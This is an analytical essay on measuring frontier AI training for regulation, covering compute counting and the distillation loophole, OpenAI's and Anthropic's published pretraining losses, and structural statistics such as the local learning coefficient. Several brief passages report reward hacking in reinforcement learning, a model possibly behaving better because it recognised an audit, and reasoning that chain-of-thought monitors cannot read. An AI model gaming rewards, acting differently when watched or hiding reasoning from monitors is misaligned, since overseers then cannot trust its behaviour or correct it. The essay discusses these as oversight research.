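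The Forum would treat independently trained models as one model, and count their combined compute, if a developer merges them and then trains the result further. A chatbot and a safety filter that have never trained together would remain two models, even when customers use them as one product. Both rules are reasonable, but a developer can also average the weights of two separately trained models and release the result without further training. The result is clearly a single model, yet the brief's requirement of some joint training seems to exclude it.

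### The distillation loophole

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), is the largest gap in most ways of counting training compute. Take a hypothetical student with 8 billion weights, trained on two trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 10^23 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

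The student's developer could therefore report 10^23, 1.7 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how far back it counted. The largest figure is about 400 times the smallest, and only the largest exceeds the EU threshold. The AI Act's recitals mention "synthetic data generation", which supports the middle figure, but they do not specify whether the teacher's own training counts.

Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total would close the loophole, but it would also affect thousands of small models that learn partly from larger ones. Many would be assigned totals that poorly reflect what they can do. Their developers often couldn't calculate those totals either, because companies that sell access to a model rarely publish its training compute. It would be more practical to require developers to name the teacher and report how many teacher-generated tokens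 they used. The regulator could then look more closely at a student whose teacher was already over the threshold. Without some such rule, even a cryptographic proof that a run stayed under a compute cap would be of little use, since the developer could have moved most of the work to another run.

### Is compute still a good proxy?

Legislators chose compute as a measure because it used to track capability well. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning, which can use a lot of compute and which the rules often miss.

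Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains how developers' reliance on pretraining helped regulators. Pretraining at scale needed so many chips and so much energy that few companies could attempt it, and regulators could track those that did. Scaling laws also let regulators predict very roughly how capable the next model would be. If developers get more of their gains from other methods, more companies could reach the frontier, and total training compute would predict capability less well. Caputo was writing in January 2025, amid reports that the largest pretraining runs had disappointed, but his argument requires only that other methods contribute a growing share of the gains.

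Reinforcement learning is training, and California's and the EU's definitions are both broad enough to include it, so a training total that omits it is the result of careless counting. The extra compute that a finished model uses to reason about a question is not training, so more careful counting would not add it to the total.

Even when training compute is counted perfectly, efficiency gains make it a weaker proxy for capability. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and describes the resulting fall in the compute needed for a given capability as massive. Models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year. Legislators may want to raise the threshold to spare smaller companies, but that would exempt even more capable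 models.

The main defence of compute, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accepts much of this. It treats a threshold as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and then to evaluations, which should determine what precautions the developer takes. Regulators would update the threshold over time and add other metrics. The paper argues that compute suits this limited job because it is quantifiable, outsiders can verify it, and it is available early, a combination no rival measure offers.

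The last advantage, that compute can be estimated before training, is the strongest. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer knows before a run starts how many chips it has booked and for how long, and how large a model it intends to train on how much data. It can therefore estimate compute with either formula. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists expected compute among the facts a company could share before a frontier run, along with the start and end dates, a description of the data and the capabilities it expects. An auditor can also compare the forecast with the final total and ask for an explanation if, for example, the run used twice its planned compute.

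This defence works better against the objection that the filter catches too many harmless models than against the objection that it misses dangerous ones. Later evaluations can correct the first mistake with some wasted effort, but a model the filter misses doesn't get evaluated. Distillation and efficiency gains both cause misses. Compute is therefore still worth reporting as a reason to examine a model, but a low total is weak evidence that no examination is needed. Separate figures for pretraining, post-training, synthetic data and discarded work would be more useful than the total alone, along with the counting method and the name of any teacher model used for distillation. Few of the releases that Islam and Zaman examined included close to this much detail.

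### How Anthropic divides its compute

A company can also report how it divides its compute among different kinds of work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this as one of three metrics for tracking AI development, along with how much AI research AI systems perform and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic said it chose compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

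According to Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), Anthropic reported that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. The safety share was 12% for the research and development led by its Claude models.

Both percentages are shares of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but multiplying that by 6% would overstate spending on safety research. A single week could also be unrepresentative, because a large pretraining run that started or finished that month would change every percentage.

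The figures depend even more on who decides what counts as safety research. Park notes that an outside check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions and let someone rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work. These definitions are hard to write, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They prefer to err by counting harmless work as capabilities research, because a company under a cap would have an incentive to relabel capabilities research as harmless.

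Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a procedure for counting and reporting compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job with its owner, chip type, time, code and data, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. It would then classify the jobs, estimate how much capacity was idle and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. Each report would include an error rate and descriptions of a random sample of projects the company had classified as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%.

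*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's task into confirming that the visible compute went where the company claims and confirming that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. The proposal is meant to help slow AI development, but it would also make the compute total for a single run easier to trust. If every chip-hour must appear in the accounts, a company can't simply omit a training run. It has to disguise the run as something else, such as idle capacity or customer traffic, or hide the chips.

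### What a total leaves out

Even an accurate compute total does not show the order of events in a training run. Shuffling the data, for example, would not change the total. The formula multiplies weights by tokens, so a model with half as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B and twice as much training data would also have the same total, but could behave quite differently. Timestamped chip logs show when a run stopped and restarted, but not what had happened to the model.

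The changes that interest researchers most can also happen during a very small share of the total compute. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied had formed within about the first 5 billion training tokens. If induction heads formed at the same point in Meta's run, they did so within the first 0.03% of the compute, and the total would have been 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP whether they formed or not.

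## Reporting pretraining loss: the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published

Pretraining loss measures how well a model learned to predict, so it is more informative than a compute total, which is the same whether a run went well or badly. Companies that keep their models private have rarely published their losses, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures on 22 November 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's on 4 December.

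OpenAI and Anthropic each published one loss figure per model, measured after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. A series of these figures shows a trend between runs. To study training dynamics within a run, an analyst needs the whole loss curve, which neither company appears to have published.

### What OpenAI measured

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the fact that a better predictor is also a better compressor, because a computer can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if a model gives it probability p. Pachocki thinks most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. If surprising new capabilities mainly emerge as compression improves, a measure of compression could be a shared yardstick for all developers.

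OpenAI computed log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity and another name for the loss, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options a model is choosing among, therefore fell from roughly 2.7 to roughly 2.1.

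These values are low partly because code is repetitive. The small Portuguese model Manacá-1B ended at 2.07 on ordinary text, and much of the difference between that and 0.76 comes from the text rather than the model. Private code has an advantage as test data because a model can't have picked it up from the public web. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement or judge how closely the test code resembles what the newer models trained on.

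Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

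He also concedes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse in the same range, as models become better at detecting tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

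### Why the loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the 13 models' log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The slope of the second line is uncertain because it is based on less than a year of releases, and METR's range for the speed-up is about four to ten times.

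A regulator would want to know which rate to expect. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four at the faster rate. At the older rate, it would take about 17 and 28 months.

The faster rate may be the result of AI systems speeding up pretraining research, in which case it could continue or even increase. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a more ordinary explanation should be the default. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used computing capacity that it could not exploit before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, which fits the date of the break. If so, the rate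 should drop again, because OpenAI can only catch up once.

The measurement may also explain part of the break. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that recent models might improve more on this test than on text in general, because the test set is code and they have trained with more emphasis on code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer put 2% more code into each token, a model of unchanged skill would go from 0.886 to 0.904 because each prediction covered more text. That would hide about ten months of progress at the older rate and make the years before the break look flatter than they were. A later switch to shorter tokens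 would exaggerate the recent fall.

The published points can't settle this. An outside analyst would need the training compute of each model, to separate larger runs from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The analyst would also need:

- the dates of the pretraining runs, since a company can release several models built on one run, or hold a finished model back for months
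- the tokenizer and the average number of bytes per token for each model
- the share of code in each model's training data
- the loss on other kinds of text
- the size of the test set, with an estimate of the error, and the period in which people or AI systems wrote the code

None of these requires publishing weights, though several are things a company would rather not tell its competitors.

METR also found that improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had not sped up as much as improvement in the loss. So whatever caused the break, a sevenfold speed-up in the loss doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

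### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's losses from Claude 1 onwards. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus reached 0.295 in February 2024. Three successive Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. In 2026 the loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, the last of which is the most capable model Anthropic uses internally.

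Anthropic's figures offer a rough check on the explanations for OpenAI's break. From Claude 1 to the last of the three Sonnets, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the unreleased November model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, or about 2.4 times as fast. This later span covers most of the period in which OpenAI's loss was falling seven times as fast as before. The companies use different scales, but a ratio between two rates at the same company doesn't depend on the scale. The comparison is crude, because it uses only a few models and misses any sharp fall at Anthropic between early 2025 and April 2026. Still, if AI assistance alone explained OpenAI's break, one would expect a speedup closer to OpenAI's at Anthropic, which also relies heavily on AI for research. Part of the break was probably specific to OpenAI, as gw's explanation implies.

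### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki is also right that loss condenses broad ability into one number, that it does not saturate as benchmarks do, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, during which a model may become riskier. Loss could therefore give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

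He mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. The table lists the examples from his reply and two recent Anthropic models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
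| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

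Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) therefore continued without any improvement in loss. If closed models behaved the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, especially to a world with a limit, where companies would put more effort into improvements that the limit didn't restrict.

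That shift of effort worries Kaplan too. A company that could not improve its pretraining would probably apply heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller model, and he thinks this could be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, he gives misalignment scores (lower is better) from automated audits of four models given the same post-training. Haiku 5.5, with the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

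The evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan answers that monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor. That may be true, but nobody has yet shown that they will keep up.

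His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would be easy to game, because a developer could make its reported loss look worse with little harm to its products. Disclosure alone doesn't create the same incentive, which is a reason to collect losses for some time before attaching consequences to them.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and estimates of how much AI is accelerating AI research and how involved people remain. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The two companies' positions are fairly close, because Pachocki had asked for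 limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly to a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, raises a related problem: companies could spend any pause in pretraining finding better ways to train, and progress might then jump when the limit is lifted.

### Loss against compute

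The case for reporting loss is stronger when the alternative is reporting compute. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains.

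A company that did so would not count as a frontier developer in California or New York, however capable its models were. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations, though better algorithms would make that threshold less effective too. Reported losses would at least reflect algorithmic gains in pretraining, which a compute total can't.

Even as a measure of prediction, loss can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Confidence lowers a model's perplexity only when the model is right, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) mathematically analyzes cases in which the more accurate model has the higher perplexity, and therefore the higher loss. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.50. Another is right 85% of the time but always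 gives its answer a probability of 0.99, so each mistake adds heavily to its loss, which is 0.70. A regulator who compared only the losses would wrongly conclude that the first model was more accurate.

### Why losses do not compare across companies

Anthropic's latest figure is 0.225 and OpenAI's is 0.732. Each company used its own text and its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not the values.

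Different tokenizers would make the two companies' losses per token hard to compare even if both used the same text. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word. Each token is shorter and easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token. Anthropic would therefore appear closer to any fixed limit than it was. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy.

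They are right about the arithmetic. The adjustment converts the loss into bits per byte, where a byte is the basic unit of stored text, about one letter in English:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, turns nats into bits, and dividing by the bytes per token removes the effect of the tokenizer. Take two models on the same text:

| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
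|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 nats | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Model B | 2.2 nats | 4.6 | 0.69 |

Model B is the better predictor, even though Model A has the lower loss per token. On the same 18,400-byte text, A makes 4,600 predictions at 2.0 nats each, a total of 9,200 nats, while B makes 4,000 predictions at 2.2 nats each, a total of 8,800. B would therefore compress the text into less space.

The conversion only puts the figures in the same units. To compare companies, a regulator would also need a shared test set, and OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic its private code. The test text would have to be secret or newer than every model's training data, because a model that has already seen the text will predict it too well. It would also need to cover many kinds of writing, because a model's perplexity on one collection of text may not carry over to others. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023)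 built the Paloma benchmark for this reason, with 546 domains of English and code.

Ivanov's study is a small working example. He used only material from after the models' training data ended, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and measured the loss on three mixtures: web text, code and miscellaneous data. Changing the mixture made little difference to his main result, which somewhat eases Ord's worry, although Ivanov studied other companies' models. The losses on individual data sets did not always agree as closely, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on just one data set.

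A shared test would also need rules that specify the passage length and which checkpoint to test. Everyone would have to use the same length because a model predicts better when it can see more of the preceding text. Customers usually have access only to the version after reinforcement learning, so an evaluator would need to run the pretrained model inside the company, or have the company run it under supervision. The test would need new text every year or so as models caught up with the old. To keep the series continuous, the evaluator could score a few older models on both the old and new text.

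### From one number per model to a curve

A limit on loss would require developers to track loss throughout a run, not only at the end. Suppose the industry agreed on a limit of 0.70. A model starts training with a much higher loss and might reach 0.70 weeks before the planned end of the run. To stop in time, the developer would have to test checkpoints on the shared text at regular intervals and forecast when the model would reach the limit.

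In a run as long as the largest K2 run, testing the model on 10 million tokens every 1,000 steps would add about a hundredth of one percent to the training compute. Because the test text stays the same, the loss curve would stay comparable when the mixture of training data changed, unlike the K2 Team's training loss. An auditor would need restarts, erased branches and the dates of changes to the training data marked on the curve.

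Unlike the 13 published points, a curve would show whether a newer model learned more from each token than an older one, for example by reaching the same loss after half as many tokens, or reached a lower loss only by training for longer. It would also show whether, of two models that finished at a loss of 0.75, one had flattened out while the other was still improving steeply when the developer stopped. This difference matters to a regulator because the second developer could resume from its last checkpoint and get a stronger model with fairly little extra compute.

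Even this curve averages over everything the model predicts. A new ability that lowers the loss by one nat on one token in a thousand would lower the average by only 0.001 nats. On OpenAI's scale, that is about two days of progress at the 2026 rate, which is too little to notice without structural statistics or a test for that ability.

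## Choosing structural statistics that could be reported

Structural monitoring means measuring during a run how the model's internal organisation or loss landscape changes, which might reveal a new ability that the average loss hides. Researchers have proposed several statistics for it, and each should meet four tests before anyone puts it on a form:

- Recipe: written instructions settle every choice, so a developer can't pick the settings after seeing the results.
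- Reproducibility: someone else with the same checkpoint and the same data gets the same answer, within a stated error.
- Comparability: a value from one run means the same as that value from another run.
- Relevance: the value has a known link to something a regulator cares about, such as a dangerous capability or a tendency to deceive.

Training compute does fairly well on the first three tests and is roughly linked to capability. The candidates below are the local learning coefficient, the sharpness of the loss landscape, behavioural phases, and features tracked across checkpoints, and none meets all four tests.

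### What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) reflects how much freedom there is to change a model's weights slightly without making its predictions worse. Take all the weights near a checkpoint whose loss is at most *a* above the checkpoint's, and call the volume they fill V(a). As *a* shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of *a*:

V(a) ≈ c × a^λ

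where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (The exact law has an extra logarithmic factor.)

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The region is a disc of area πa, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the other weight has no effect, the region becomes a strip of width 2√a, and λ falls to ½. A loss of 100w₁² + 100w₂² is steeper and gives a much smaller disc, but the area still shrinks in proportion to *a*, so λ remains 1. The LLC reflects how degenerate the landscape is, not how steep it is. A low value means that the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, and researchers often treat the LLC as a measure of the model's effective complexity.

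Nobody can calculate that volume for billions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use this estimator:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of sampled nearby weights − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the sample size and β is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler is biased towards weights with a low loss. The sampler is a program that starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. At each step it draws a batch of text, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler can move away from the checkpoint without raising the loss much, so the estimate stays low. If nβ is 30, the checkpoint's loss is 2.4 and the sampled weights have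 an average loss of 5.9, the estimate is 30 × 3.5 = 105.

### The settings behind an estimate

An LLC value means little without the sampler's settings. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of open Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The table shows their settings for the largest model.

| Setting | What it does | Effect of changing it | Value for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
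|---|---|---|---|
| nβ | Sets the preference for low loss and multiplies the result | The two effects should cancel out, but in practice they don't | 30 |
| Localisation strength (γ) | Pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint | If it is too weak, the sampler escapes to better weights; if it is too strong, the estimate mostly reflects the pull | 300 |
| Step size | Sets how far each step moves the weights | If it is too small, the estimate stays near zero; if it is too large, the estimate explodes | 3 × 10^−6 |
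| Steps per chain | Sets how long each sampling run lasts | With too few steps, the loss has not levelled off | 100 |
| Chains | Sets the number of independent sampling runs | With too few chains, the error is hard to judge | 4 |
| Probe data and batch size | Supplies the text on which the program measures loss | Different text gives a different landscape | Batches of 32 passages from the Pile, 2,048 tokens each |

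A report should also give the random seed, the number of early steps discarded, and the exact sampling algorithm. Hoogland and colleagues reset the seed at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve. Urdshals and colleagues used a variant that adapts the step size to each weight, and they merged some of the model's weights into neighbouring layers before measuring. This merging leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can change the estimate, because the sampler's pull depends on distances between weights.

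A formula shows how far the settings matter. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out the estimate for a loss that rises quadratically in every direction. In terms of the settings above, each direction adds

½ × nβμ ÷ (nβμ + γ)

where μ is the curvature in that direction. With the Pythia settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 adds 0.25. Lowering γ from 300 to 100 raises that to 0.375, and doubling nβ instead raises it to 0.33. It reaches the theoretical ½ only when there is no pull at all. The model is the same in each case. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers varied only the sampler for one trained model. They found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate, and concluded that anyone comparing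 estimates must hold the settings constant.

That advice is hard to follow across models of different sizes. Urdshals and colleagues had to reduce the step size from 10^−3 for their smallest model to 3 × 10^−6 for their largest. They focus on tracking a single model with the same settings throughout training, hypothesizing that the settings then don't distort comparisons between its checkpoints. If that is right, LLC values are somewhat comparable within a run but only slightly comparable between runs.

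There is no fixed recipe yet for choosing the sampling settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers plot the loss during sampling for each kind of model and reject settings if the plot has large spikes, doesn't level off or differs between chains. A regulator would have to turn those visual judgements into numerical limits. It would also have to check the settings on early checkpoints, because Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning.

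Reproducibility looks more achievable, since an auditor with the same weights, data, code and seed should get nearly the same number. A reproducible number can still be wrong, but mathematicians know the true value for some models. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports estimates close to the true values in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network, with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark of models with known values. A reporting rule could require a developer to check its sampler against one of these known values first.

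The true value isn't known for large language models, but there are signs that the estimates are far from it. Urdshals and colleagues got values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and call them unrealistic. An estimate of 105 at their nβ also means that the sampled weights have a loss 3.5 nats above the checkpoint's. In the example above, this would raise perplexity from 11 to about 365, so the "nearby" models would be almost useless. Ji and colleagues confirm the problem in a Pythia model with a billion weights. Sampling with standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size, and when they used a pull strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the estimate reflected little except the pull.

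The estimates do track how precisely a model's weights must be stored, though. Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated LLC (R² of 0.98 or more). A regulator might prefer the rounding test because it has fewer settings and needs no random sampling.

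### Five stages in a small language model

The best evidence for using the LLC to detect developmental stages comes from an experiment by Hoogland and colleagues. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights for 50,000 steps and estimated the LLC at checkpoints. They smoothed the resulting curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. This gave five stages, and separate measurements of the model's behaviour and internal parts showed what was happening in four of them.

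| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use the position of each token |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token formed; the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to make better use of earlier text |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

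Hoogland and colleagues compared five training runs with different random seeds. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, and the fifth stage split further in three. This agreement is encouraging, but the stage boundaries depend on how often the program saves checkpoints, how much the researchers smooth the curve, whether they use the logarithm of time, and how flat a plateau must be. Once someone has fixed these choices, a computer can find the stages without human judgement. Even so, a later study of the same model puts the ends of the third and fourth stages at steps 9,000 and 17,500. The difference from the earlier estimates is small, but a legal duty to report within days of a boundary would need a rule for handling it.

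The stages are much harder to see in larger models. Urdshals and colleagues measured the LLC of Pythia checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, and it rose smoothly in every model with more than 70 million weights.

### Sharpness

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss landscape at a checkpoint. Researchers usually report either the largest curvature in any direction or the sum over all directions, called the trace. Both come from the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. A recipe needs to specify the figure, the probe text and the numerical method, but it has no temperature or pull to tune, so an auditor could repeat the calculation fairly easily. A developer might also be able to certify sharpness with a zero-knowledge proof, without handing over the weights.

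Comparing sharpness between runs is harder, because two models with identical behaviour can differ greatly in sharpness. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and has a loss of (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictions and a loss of zero. Sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. In theory the LLC is ½ for both.

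Sharpness has a mixed record at detecting development. Hoogland and colleagues tried it on a second model, with about 50,000 weights, that had learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries that the LLC did. Ji and colleagues got better results from a closely related measure, the Fisher trace, which measures how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights move. They disabled parts of the billion-weight Pythia model to find which ones help it match brackets, then measured all 144 of its components at 154 checkpoints. When a component's Fisher trace changed, its importance to the task tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51.

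Much of that correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so the trace was a poor guide to which component had changed. The study also found that close to the checkpoint, where predictions stay intact, curvature accounted for nearly all of the LLC estimate, so sampling added very little. Yet the sampler that strayed too far tracked the model's learning of the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, while none of the local measures did. Settings that are wrong in theory may sometimes be more useful in practice, which makes it difficult to say what the official recipe should be.

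### Behavioural phases

A developer can record how the model's predictions change instead of measuring its geometry. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares language models' predictions with those of n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using only how often those sequences occur in the training data. A 1-gram model uses only the word's overall frequency, while a 5-gram model uses the previous four words.

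At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues measured how closely each language model's probabilities matched those of n-gram models from n = 1 to n = 5. The match peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for word pairs, then for progressively longer sequences. They found this order in 1,418 model instances (combinations of model, seed and checkpoint), covering three architectures, two training datasets and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the surrounding text together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words.

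This statistic is the best of the four candidates on recipe and comparability. The test words and the formula are public, and the method works on words, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer. An auditor would need access to the training data to count the sequences, or would have to trust the developer's counts.

The weak point is relevance, partly because the result is so consistent. If every model goes through the same phases, they do not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The phases also concern sequences of at most five words, whereas a regulator is interested in abilities that probably appear much later. An engineer could still use the phases as a health check, because a run that departed from the usual order might have a fault.

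### Features tracked across checkpoints

A developer that knows which feature to look for can measure it at every checkpoint. Induction heads are the best-studied example. The usual test is to give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measure how much each head attends, at each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. The average, called the prefix-matching score, is between 0 and 1, and anyone with the checkpoint can compute it in moments.

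Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used this score to ask when the heads appear. They trained models of 50 to 350 million weights with different batch sizes and passage lengths, added existing models of up to 7 billion weights, and fitted a formula:

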